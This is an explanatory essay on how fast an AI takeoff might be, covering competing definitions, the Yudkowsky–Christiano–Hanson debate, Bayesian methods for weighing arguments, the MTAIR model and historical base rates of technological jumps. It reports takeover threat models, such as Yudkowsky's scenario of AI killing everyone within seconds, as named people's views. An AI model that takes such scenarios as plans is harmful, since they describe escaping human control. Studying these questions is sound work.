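# Weighing and combining arguments about the speed of AI takeoff

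## What takeoff speed means, and who disagrees about it

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that has limited effect on the world to AI far more capable than people. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens, and published estimates range from seconds to a decade or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate, explains that the speed matters in practice because in a slow takeoff people can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and governments have time to react, while in a fast one the safety work has to exist already.

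Two people can find the same arguments equally sound and still assign very different probabilities to a fast takeoff. They may have started with different expectations, since someone who thinks big technological jumps almost never happen needs more persuading than someone who thinks they are common. They may disagree about whether several arguments give separate reasons or repeat the same one. Often, though, they are estimating different things, because "fast takeoff" has no single meaning.

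### Ways of measuring the speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Human-level AI is roughly what most writers now call AGI, meaning AI that can do about all the cognitive work people can do. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These categories are broad, and *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's reconstruction of his argument, ends with a transition "within minutes to years", which could be either fast or moderate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, points out that people seldom specify what would count as a takeoff.

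In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by current standards. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while world output now takes between fifteen and twenty-five years to double, depending on the estimate.

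Tom Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom does. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone now doing those tasks. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. At 20%, AI could add something like $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever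 it was profitable.

The size of a discontinuity is a different kind of measure because it compares an advance with the trend before it. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a study by the research group AI Impacts, measures this size as the number of years of past progress gained in one advance. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 2 points a year, and a new system raises it by 30 points at once. The discontinuity is then 15 years, because the earlier trend would have taken that long to add 30 points.

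More recent forecasts start from milestones in AI research. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, elifland, bhalstead and colleagues (2025) forecast when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence, which they define as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between the two milestones is another measure of takeoff speed, one that doesn't use world output.

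These measures can give opposite results for the same history. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues against relying on output because AI might improve gradually for years and have no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. A comment under that post, evidently by Christiano, tests the idea with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output.

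If human output stays at 1 and AI output multiplies by g every year, with g greater than 2, world output first doubles within a single year when AI output begins that year at 1/(g − 2). For example, if AI output triples annually, it grows from 1 to 3 during that year, and world output grows from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and world output was about 1.01. World output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff barely counts as "slow" under Christiano's test.

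If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, a figure invented for illustration, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. By then, AI growth has raised world output by about 12%, so no four-year doubling has taken place and the same test returns "fast". In both cases AI output stays on its trend, so the discontinuity is zero by AI Impacts' measure.

The model is too simple, as the comment explains. People and AI systems will probably complement each other to some degree, which slows takeoff, and a large share of AI labour may go into improving AI, which speeds it up. Davidson separately distrusts output as a measure because AI ability could grow explosively while bottlenecks prevent or delay most of the effect on GDP.

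Davidson's measure and Bostrom's do not conflict, since Davidson's interval ends about where Bostrom's begins, but either interval could be short without the other being short. Davidson's best guesses are about three years for the first and less than one for the second. Progress could then be continuous throughout and still very steep, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares to skiing down Mount Everest.

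### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separated two hypotheses that writers had often discussed together. Sudden emergence is a jump to AGI, in which AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until an extremely capable one appears. Explosive aftermath is a rapid transformation of AI's abilities after AGI arrives, however gradual that arrival was. People have used "hard takeoff" for both, and according to the wiki entry *Sudden emergence*, it is often unclear which one a speaker means.

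An argument can be good evidence for one of these and have no bearing on the other. One example involves whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain in software. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of an attempt to map the whole debate as a probabilistic model, treats it as a likely case of "missing gears". A project 99% of the way to a working emulation presumably has nothing like 99% of the abilities of one. So if AGI comes through whole brain emulation, it will probably come suddenly.

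But what happens next is a separate question. A working emulation can do what one human brain can do. Whether a large number of them could quickly produce something much better depends on how hard further improvements in intelligence are to find, and on whether research is limited by thinking or by something slower, such as physical experiments. The missing gears argument settles neither point, so it supports only the first hypothesis. Somebody who files it under "reasons to expect a fast takeoff" has counted it as support for both. To avoid this mistake, people need to specify the claim before they weigh the evidence. They can weigh arguments for "AGI will arrive more than ten years ahead of trend" or "superintelligence will follow AGI within a year", but "takeoff will be fast" is too vague because it could mean either.

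### The positions

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* condenses the debate into four positions, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist; Christiano; Robin Hanson, an economist; and an unnamed sceptic. The table below follows that summary but replaces its term "high-level machine intelligence" with "AGI". An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. In "roughly hyperbolic" growth, each doubling takes less time than the last.

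| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around AGI, leaving self-improvement aside | Yes | No | No | No |
| Growth of the world economy after AGI | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete doublings on the way, each taking around a year | Doubles every few weeks to months | Doubles over years or longer |
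| Ability spread across many comparably powerful systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano, the usual opponents, give the same answer in the first row because both expect AI to eventually improve AI explosively. They disagree about how much AI will have changed the world before then. Hanson rejects the explosion but still expects an economy that doubles in months. The sceptic's column includes even an economy that doubles every five years, growing about 15% a year.

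The views in the table date from different times, which the table doesn't show. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected at the time that takeoff would last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when you start counting, while Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

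Yudkowsky still held his view as firmly as before in September 2021, when he went through Christiano's essay line by line in a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The growth row of the table fits him rather badly. He said he mainly expected the economy to grow at 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. He was happy to accept Christiano's test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the one-year doubling. He thought no four-year doubling would come first.

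Hanson revisited his position after the release of ChatGPT, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Again*, and changed little. He expects the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries that would last roughly a decade and leave output doubling every few months or faster. His view of the cause has shifted somewhat. He used to picture the first human-level AIs as emulated brains, but in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he now allows that they may take "more alien forms". He adds that another transition, to still faster growth, might plausibly follow within a year or two.

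Christiano is the one who has changed his estimates. In his comment on the output test, he recalls giving 30% to a fast takeoff when he wrote the essay and says he would now give 40% to 50%. (Astral Codex Ten put his estimate at about a third in April 2022.) He explains that almost all of that probability is for scenarios that barely count as fast under his own test, because the four-year doubling only just fails to come first. Over the same period, his probability for the kind of abrupt scenario that Yudkowsky's side describes kept falling, to below 10%. So he moved away from Yudkowsky on whether AI will jump, even as he became more confident of a fast takeoff.

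### Prior, evidence and posterior

Once a claim is definite, probability theory gives a rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift one's view of it. The odds on a claim are the probability p that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% is thus odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. Conversely, odds of a to b equal a probability of a/(a + b).

The prior is the probability one gives to the claim before considering the argument at hand, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Bayes' rule, which follows directly from the definition of conditional probability, is

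P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

and the same holds for the claim's being false:

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the probability of seeing the evidence at all, which is often hard to estimate. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

posterior odds = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × prior odds

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

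As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives sudden emergence a prior probability of 10%, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if sudden emergence is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain a sudden emergence and 900 do not. If the evidence appears in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, it appears in 60 and 180 futures respectively. Sudden emergence happens in 60 of those 240 futures, or 25%.

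A second reader starts at 50% and agrees about the strength of the evidence. Her odds triple from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The two readers were 40 percentage points apart and are now 50 apart, but her odds are still nine times his. Since they already agree about the evidence, only an argument about the prior could bring them closer.

Finally, suppose the evidence was the point about missing gears, and the first reader also gives an explosive aftermath a 10% probability. The missing gears are about as likely to exist whether or not AI improves explosively after AGI, so the likelihood ratio for this claim is close to 1, and his probability should stay at about 10%.

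## How strong one argument is, and how independent arguments add up

The likelihood ratio also measures how strong an argument is, if we treat the consideration the argument offers as the evidence E. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it, so ratios of 3 and 1/3 are equally strong in opposite directions. When the ratio is 1, E has no bearing on the claim, even if E is true and interesting.

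An argument can sound much more convincing than its likelihood ratio warrants, because people tend to ask how well the evidence fits the claim, P(E | H), and forget to ask how well it fits the alternatives. For example, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write a working app from a short prompt, although nobody had programmed any knowledge of app-writing into it. Some people took this as a sign that AI is easy to improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a feat had a probability of 0.9 if AI is easy to improve all the way to human level and beyond. If improvement instead becomes hard only near human level, a model far below that level might still have managed the app, with a probability of perhaps 0.7. The ratio is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which raises a probability of 50% only to 56%.

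An argument's strength is also different from the probability of its conclusion. An argument with a ratio of 20 is very strong, but it raises a claim that starts at 0.1% to only about 2%. Someone who starts at 90% will be at about 92% after hearing a weak argument with a ratio of 1.2, but nearly all of that confidence was there before the argument.

The ratio also depends on how likely a reader thinks each of the possibilities covered by "not-H" is. Let H be the claim that superintelligence will follow AGI within a year. If H is false, the gap could be three years or fifty. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that some piece of evidence has a probability of 0.6 if the gap is under a year, 0.5 if it is one to ten years, and 0.1 if it is longer. One reader thinks that if the gap isn't under a year, it is 80% likely to be under ten. For him, P(E | not-H) is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42,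 and the ratio is about 1.4. Another reader reverses the 80% and the 20% and gets 0.18, for a ratio of about 3.3. They agree on how probable the evidence is for each length of gap, but disagree about how strong the argument is because they disagree about how long the gap would be if H is false. They can find this out only by splitting "not-H" into its parts.

### Content and form

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have defended this way of measuring the strength of everyday arguments. *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) examines three textbook fallacies: the argument from ignorance (nobody has shown that a claim is false, so it is true), the circular argument and the slippery slope. Hahn and Oaksford found that each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, and concluded that something other than form makes the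 bad examples bad. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) presents a Bayesian theory in which two arguments of the same form can differ in strength because of their content.

One argument from ignorance about takeoff is that AI will not jump far above its trend when AGI arrives, because nobody has seen it do so before. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a smooth record would be if a jump were coming, compared with if none were. If jumps are a general feature of AI research, the probability of a smooth record might be perhaps 0.3 if a jump is coming and 0.9 if not. The ratio is 1/3, which is fairly strong evidence against a jump. But if the jump would come from one last missing component, the earlier record would be smooth in either case, and the ratio might be 0.85/0.9, or almost 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people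 can accept the same record and reason in the same way, yet disagree about the strength of the evidence because they disagree about how a jump would come about.

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A normative theory of argument strength*, argue that a standard for argument strength is more than a matter of taste, that probability theory might supply it, and that the objections to Bayesian probability in the argumentation literature can be answered. But probability theory only requires a person's numbers to be consistent with each other, so someone who uses a likelihood ratio of 3 where 1.1 would be right will get a consistent but wrong answer.

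### Arguments that report nothing new

Most arguments about takeoff don't report a new observation. Yudkowsky, for instance, has argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of data. Many of the people who heard this already knew roughly how large the genome is. If they were certain of E beforehand, then P(E) = 1, and the definition of conditional probability gives

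P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H)

so the fact cannot change the probability of anything. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Clark Glymour raised it in 1980, and the standard example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit departs slightly from what Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the difference, physicists treated it as strong support for his theory, although the orbit was old news.

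Daniel Garber, another philosopher, replied in 1983 that Einstein had learned a new fact, that his theory implies the orbit. Simple versions of probability theory rule this out because they assume a reasoner already sees every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real person does. Garber proved that a person can be unsure of such logical connections and still have consistent probabilities, so discovering a connection can count as evidence. His proof doesn't guarantee that the discovery will raise the theory's probability, and other philosophers have disputed whether it explains why the orbit itself is evidence.

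For takeoff, this means treating the discovery of an argument as the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that someone could find a good argument from the genome for easy AI progress if progress really is easy, and a 30% chance if it isn't. When she first hears a good one, the likelihood ratio is 2. Hearing the same argument again from someone else has a ratio of 1. So does an argument that clever advocates could have constructed whichever side was right, which is a serious worry on a question that people have debated for many years.

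Another way around the problem is to ask how probable E would have seemed to someone who didn't yet know it. This is easier to apply to a long list of familiar facts, but it doesn't specify what else that person knows. Either method works for a given argument, but using both would double-count the argument, once for the fact and once for the discovery of its significance.

### Doubts about premise, relevance and reasoning

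So far we have assumed that E is certain and that its bearing on AI is clear. In practice, we may doubt whether the premise is true, whether it is relevant to AI, or whether the reasoning is sound. These doubts require different calculations. All numbers in this part are invented unless attributed to a named source.

Let H be the claim that AI remains easy to improve around the human level, and let E be a claim about human evolution that has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false, a ratio of 3. A reader who starts at 50% on H should go to 75% if she learns that E is true. If she learns that E is false, she should go to 12.5%, because E had a 0.1 probability of being false if H is true and 0.7 if H is false.

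Often she learns neither, because biologists disagree. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, gave a rule for this case in the 1960s. If q is her new probability for E, then

new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not-E) × (1 − q)

provided that whatever changed her mind about E hasn't changed what E would imply about H. If she ends up 80% sure of the claim, her probability for H becomes 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 12.5%, which is 62.5%.

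Under this rule, an argument with a doubtful premise may give its conclusion no support, or even count against it. Before she looked into the biology, she expected E with a probability of 60%, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. If her reading leaves her at 60%, H stays at 50%. If it leaves her at 50%, H falls to about 44%, because the evolutionary claim now seems less likely to her than it did before.

A premise may also be beyond doubt and have little to do with AI. Evolution worked by blind selection over millions of years, and the difficulties it met may not be the ones that engineers will meet. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the evolutionary fact bears on AI at all, and that otherwise it has a probability of 0.6 whether AI is easy or hard to improve. Then

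P(E | easy) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69

P(E | hard) = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51

and the ratio drops from 3 to 0.69/0.51, or about 1.35. The reader who started at 50% now goes to 57.5% instead of 75%. If she is also only 80% sure of the fact itself, Jeffrey's rule brings her to about 54%.

Doubt about whether a fact is relevant to AI limits the strength of any argument based on it, even if the fact would be decisive if relevant. For example, a fact might have a 30% chance of bearing on AI, as before, and if it does, be certain if AI is easy to improve and impossible if it is hard. The fact's overall probability is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.42 = 0.72 if AI is easy to improve and 0.3 × 0 + 0.42 = 0.42 if it is hard, a ratio of only about 1.7. However much more we learn about the evolution of apes, the ratio can exceed that limit only if the case for the analogy with AI improves.

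Sceptics will also lose some of their faith in the analogy. A reader who starts at 10% on easy improvement gives the original fact a probability of only 0.36 if it bears on AI, and 0.6 if it does not. When she learns that the fact is true, she should lower the chance that it is relevant from 30% to about 20%, and raise easy improvement from 10% to 13%. She is following the same rule as everyone else, though an enthusiast may think she is changing her standards to avoid the conclusion.

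The remaining doubt is about the reasoning. It matters most for arguments that end in a probability, such as the forecast of a mathematical model. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the figure is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the probability one actually wants is

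P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million. That is a thousand times the expert's figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

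A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this range is a lower bound on the share of papers with flaws.

They divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the particular model built from it may be, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations. Writing T, M and C for the theory, model and calculations being in order, and assuming that slips in calculation don't depend on the quality of the other two,

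P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

An argument's calculations can also be wrong. Audits of spreadsheets in real use have found error rates of around 88%, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws in about 11% of its statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues don't require a theory or model to be correct, only adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. Newton's mechanics does this for many purposes.

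Davidson's takeoff forecast can be broken down in the same way. It rests on economic theories of how research effort turns into progress, a particular set of equations for AI, and the code that runs them. If someone gives these an 80%, 60% and 95% chance of being right, multiplying them gives the whole argument a 46% chance of being sound. A model like this might also be adequate for deciding between a three-year takeoff and a thirty-year one, but not between three years and one year.

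Ord and colleagues focus on very small probabilities and note that correcting for possible flaws in an argument hardly changes a moderate probability, perhaps moving it from 10% to 10.001%. That holds when flaws are rare. But takeoff forecasts are moderate probabilities based on arguments that may well be wrong, so the correction can be large. Suppose a model puts the probability of an intelligence explosion at 90%, and a reader thinks the model has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, she would return to her earlier estimate of 20%. Her overall estimate should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%.

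The 20% matters as much as the 90%. If the model fails, her probability of an explosion returns to roughly where it began rather than falling to zero. Ord and colleagues consider this term the harder one to estimate. People leave it out when they only multiply a model's forecast by their trust in the model, which here would give 45%.

Arguments that something is impossible should also be weighted by how likely they are to be sound. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued that an intelligence explosion cannot happen, partly because intelligence is always specialised to a situation. Someone who thinks this argument is 70% likely to be sound, and who would otherwise give an explosion a 40% chance, is left with a 12% chance (0.3 × 40%), which is still well above zero.

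A second argument reduces this kind of doubt if any flaws it has are independent of the flaws in the first. In the example of the one in a billion catastrophe, if a second argument gave the same figure and also had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail would be one in a million. The risk from mistakes would then fall from one in a million to one in a billion, as long as the catastrophe is no more likely when both arguments fail than when only one does.

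Anyone who applies several of these corrections has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. If a reader has already lowered a ratio from 3 to 1.35 because evolution may not resemble engineering, she shouldn't lower it again because "the argument may be unsound" unless she has another flaw in mind.

### Combining independent arguments

Suppose there are now two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2. The odds form of Bayes' rule applies to the pair as it does to one, so the ratio needed is P(E1 and E2 | H) / P(E1 and E2 | not-H). By the definition of conditional probability,

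P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H and E1)

and likewise for not-H. The combined ratio is therefore the ratio for E1 multiplied by the ratio that E2 has for somebody who already knows E1. This is always true, and it needs no assumption about independence. The difficulty is that people usually estimate the strength of each argument separately, as though it were the only one they had heard.

Conditional independence is what lets them multiply these separate estimates. E1 and E2 are conditionally independent given H if

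P(E2 | H and E1) = P(E2 | H)

which means that once H is known to be true, learning E1 tells you nothing more about E2. The same has to hold when H is known to be false. Then the combined ratio is simply the product of the two, and with more arguments

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 × …

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log ratio 1 + log ratio 2 + log ratio 3 + …

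An argument in favour adds to the total, an argument against subtracts from it, and an irrelevant one adds zero. The table shows an invented case with a prior of 10% and four arguments.

| | Ratio | Logarithm (base 10) | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | −0.954 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Argument 1 | 3 | +0.477 | 3 : 9 | 25% |
| Argument 2 | 2 | +0.301 | 6 : 9 | 40% |
| Argument 3 | 1.5 | +0.176 | 9 : 9 | 50% |
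| Argument 4 | 0.5 | −0.301 | 4.5 : 9 | 33% |

The logarithms sum to −0.301, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. Argument 4 exactly cancels argument 2, and the order of the arguments doesn't affect the result. Percentage points are a poor guide to strength here. Arguments 1 and 2 each add 15 points, although argument 1 is considerably stronger, and argument 4 removes 17, although it is as strong as argument 2.

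Conditional independence is easy to confuse with plain independence, but two pieces of good evidence for the same claim won't be independent outright. Suppose two facts each have a probability of 0.9 if AI is easy to improve and 0.3 if it is hard. Someone who gives easy improvement a 50% probability expects each fact with a probability of 60%. Learning one fact raises her probability for easy improvement to 75%, which raises her probability for the other fact to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, also 75%. Each fact makes the other more likely only because it makes easy improvement more likely. If she already knew that AI is easy to improve, the second fact would have a probability of 0.9 whether or not she knew the first. If the two facts are also linked in some other way, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts part of the same support twice.

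### The MTAIR classifier

Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), the project that produced *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, has applied this method to the real arguments. Davidmanheim explained in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) that the project set out to turn its map of debates about catastrophic risk from AI into software that can take probability estimates. Each claim in the map is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second.

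The relevant part of the map covers analogies. People arguing about takeoff often appeal to other cases in which intelligence developed, or to examples of intelligence itself. The MTAIR team sorted these appeals into five areas, and the table gives one claim from each.

| Area | A claim from that area | What it suggests about improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Intelligence rose much faster in our ancestors than in earlier primates, without hugely more selection for it | Easy |
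| Machine learning | Citations are no more concentrated on a few breakthrough papers than in other fields | Hard |
| Culture and history | The scientific method, a change in how people organised their thinking, suddenly gave them far more control over nature | Easy |
| History of AI | Scaling up computing power and data has brought large gains in ability | Easy |
| The human brain | The neocortex has much the same structure throughout | Easy |

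The team thought that people on both sides move from the analogy to an unstated belief about how AI progress works, and from that belief to a view of takeoff, so they didn't draw an arrow from each of these claims straight to "fast takeoff". They took this belief to be about how hard it is to make an AI somewhat more intelligent. They therefore asked whether such improvements are difficult when AI is at about the human level, and whether the difficulty grows exponentially or faster beyond that level.

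To answer them, the team used a naive Bayes classifier, a standard tool in machine learning. As Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt explain, such a classifier estimates from training data how probable each attribute is given each class, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable class for a new case. A spam filter, for example, might estimate how often certain words appear in spam and in ordinary mail. The classifier is called naive because it assumes that the attributes are conditionally independent given the class, so their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. In MTAIR's version, the classes are "improvements are easy" and "improvements are hard", and the attributes are the claims from the five areas.

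The team chose this method mainly because it separates whether a claim is true from how relevant it is. Biologists can use evidence from their own field to judge whether intelligence rose quickly in human ancestors. How much more likely such a rise would be if AI is easy to improve is another question, and the team thought people should usually be much less certain about it. Each question has its own input in the model, so two users can agree on the biology but disagree on its relevance, or the reverse, and see which disagreement affects the result more.

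MTAIR's "relevance" is the pair of probabilities that make up the likelihood ratio, so any doubt about the analogy has to go into those numbers. A user with the doubts described earlier would enter 0.69 and 0.51, while an enthusiast would enter 0.9 and 0.3. The difference grows quickly as facts are combined. If, for illustration, each of the five areas supplied one established fact with a ratio of 3, all pointing towards easy improvement, their combined ratio would be 243, which would raise a 10% prior to 96%. If each fact independently had only a 30% chance of bearing on AI, each ratio would be about 1.35, and the same five facts would raise the 10% prior to about 33%.

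A claim also has to be definite enough to have a ratio, and one reader of the project's work questioned whether the node about machine learning was. The node's claim was that machine learning shows easy improvements, but it didn't specify whether this meant today's methods or the methods that will eventually produce AGI. Someone who thinks a major insight is still missing will see today's methods as a dead end and hard to improve, but may expect very rapid progress once the insight arrives. For them, evidence that current systems are hard to improve doesn't count against a fast takeoff. The team replied that they meant the node to cover more than the single-insight view, and that a later part of the model dealt with the different routes to AGI.

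*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the parts of the model that deal with takeoff itself, which use the classifier's answers. If improvements are difficult around the human level, AGI probably needs many separate breakthroughs, so the last one is less likely to produce a jump. If the difficulty doesn't grow too quickly beyond that level, one of the conditions for an intelligence explosion is met. If there is no explosion, the model estimates a new rate of economic growth from past transitions such as the Industrial Revolution, then adjusts it up or down using the same answers. One judgement about how hard AI is to improve can therefore affect all three conclusions.

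Although the independence assumption is crude, it often does surprisingly little harm in ordinary classification. *Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier* reports that the naive method beat several more sophisticated ones on a large number of data sets, and that this was not because the attributes in those data sets were independent. But a classifier only has to put the right class first. If the correct odds are 3 to 1 and the naive method gives 9 to 1, it still chooses the right class. For takeoff, people want the probability itself, and the same error would give them 90% instead of 75%.

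A spam filter also has thousands of labelled messages to learn from, but there are no past worlds labelled "easy" or "hard", so MTAIR's probabilities have to come from people's judgement. In 2021 the team was still largely planning the quantitative part of the work. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the project's post on gathering expert opinion, explains that team members had tried their methods on one another but not yet on outside experts. They had decided to find out first whether experts mean the same thing by the same words. In one exercise, participants sorted cards with AI safety terms on them into groups and explained their choices. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes an initial software implementation that can incorporate probability estimates.

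The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", or reasons to distrust the model as a whole. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* lists the unreliability of long-term forecasting, the chance that the model's structure is wrong, badly chosen reference classes, cognitive biases, and possibilities nobody has thought of. These play the same role for the whole model as P(not-A) plays for a single argument in the formula for soundness. Including them can move a confident result back towards what one would believe without the model.

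Building such a model by hand takes weeks. In a student thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to do it in minutes. His system uses language models to lay out the claims in a written argument as a network and then attach probabilities to them. He applied it to Joe Carlsmith's well-known argument about power-seeking AI, and he describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary. Even a perfect extraction would recover only the probabilities the argument's author had in mind, and somebody would still have to judge whether a ratio of 3 should have been 1.35.

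## Priors from the history of technology and economic growth

The calculations so far have started from assumed priors. History can supply better ones, but only for a specific claim. One has to choose a set of comparable past cases (the reference class) and find how often the event happened among them (the base rate). Then one has to decide how many chances AI will have to produce such an event, and people can disagree at every one of these steps.

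People who doubt that AI capabilities will jump usually cite the history of individual technologies, where jumps are uncommon. People who expect an enormous acceleration cite world economic growth, which has sped up a great deal over thousands of years.

### Jumps in past technologies

In 2018 AI Impacts called the base rate of large technological jumps "extremely low", having verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. It kept searching, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), completed in April 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

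According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers drew these trends from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, so the trends are not a random sample. Sources included friends, social media, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and a public bounty, which Discover reported as $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers then looked for historical data on measures that each technology might have affected, and set aside many suggestions for which they found no data. They also skipped measures that nobody cares about.

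They sized each jump in years of earlier progress, subtracting the time that had passed since the last record:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past yearly progress − years since the last value

If a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once doesn't count as a discontinuity. For exponential trends, the calculation uses percentage growth instead.

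The result depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The team therefore also judged whether each jump was a clear break from a well-established trend, and called those that were "robust".

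| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 robust jumps of more than a hundred years: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

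Katja Grace, who led the work, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed, but her team later came across many where they weren't particularly looking for them (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

### From counts to a prior

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a robust jump worth over a hundred years of progress at some point. This fraction can't be used directly as a prior for AI, because some of the trends cover thousands of years and a takeoff might last ten. AI Impacts gives two yearly rates for such jumps. Averaging the trends' separate rates gives 0.1%, and dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years across all trends gives 0.02%.

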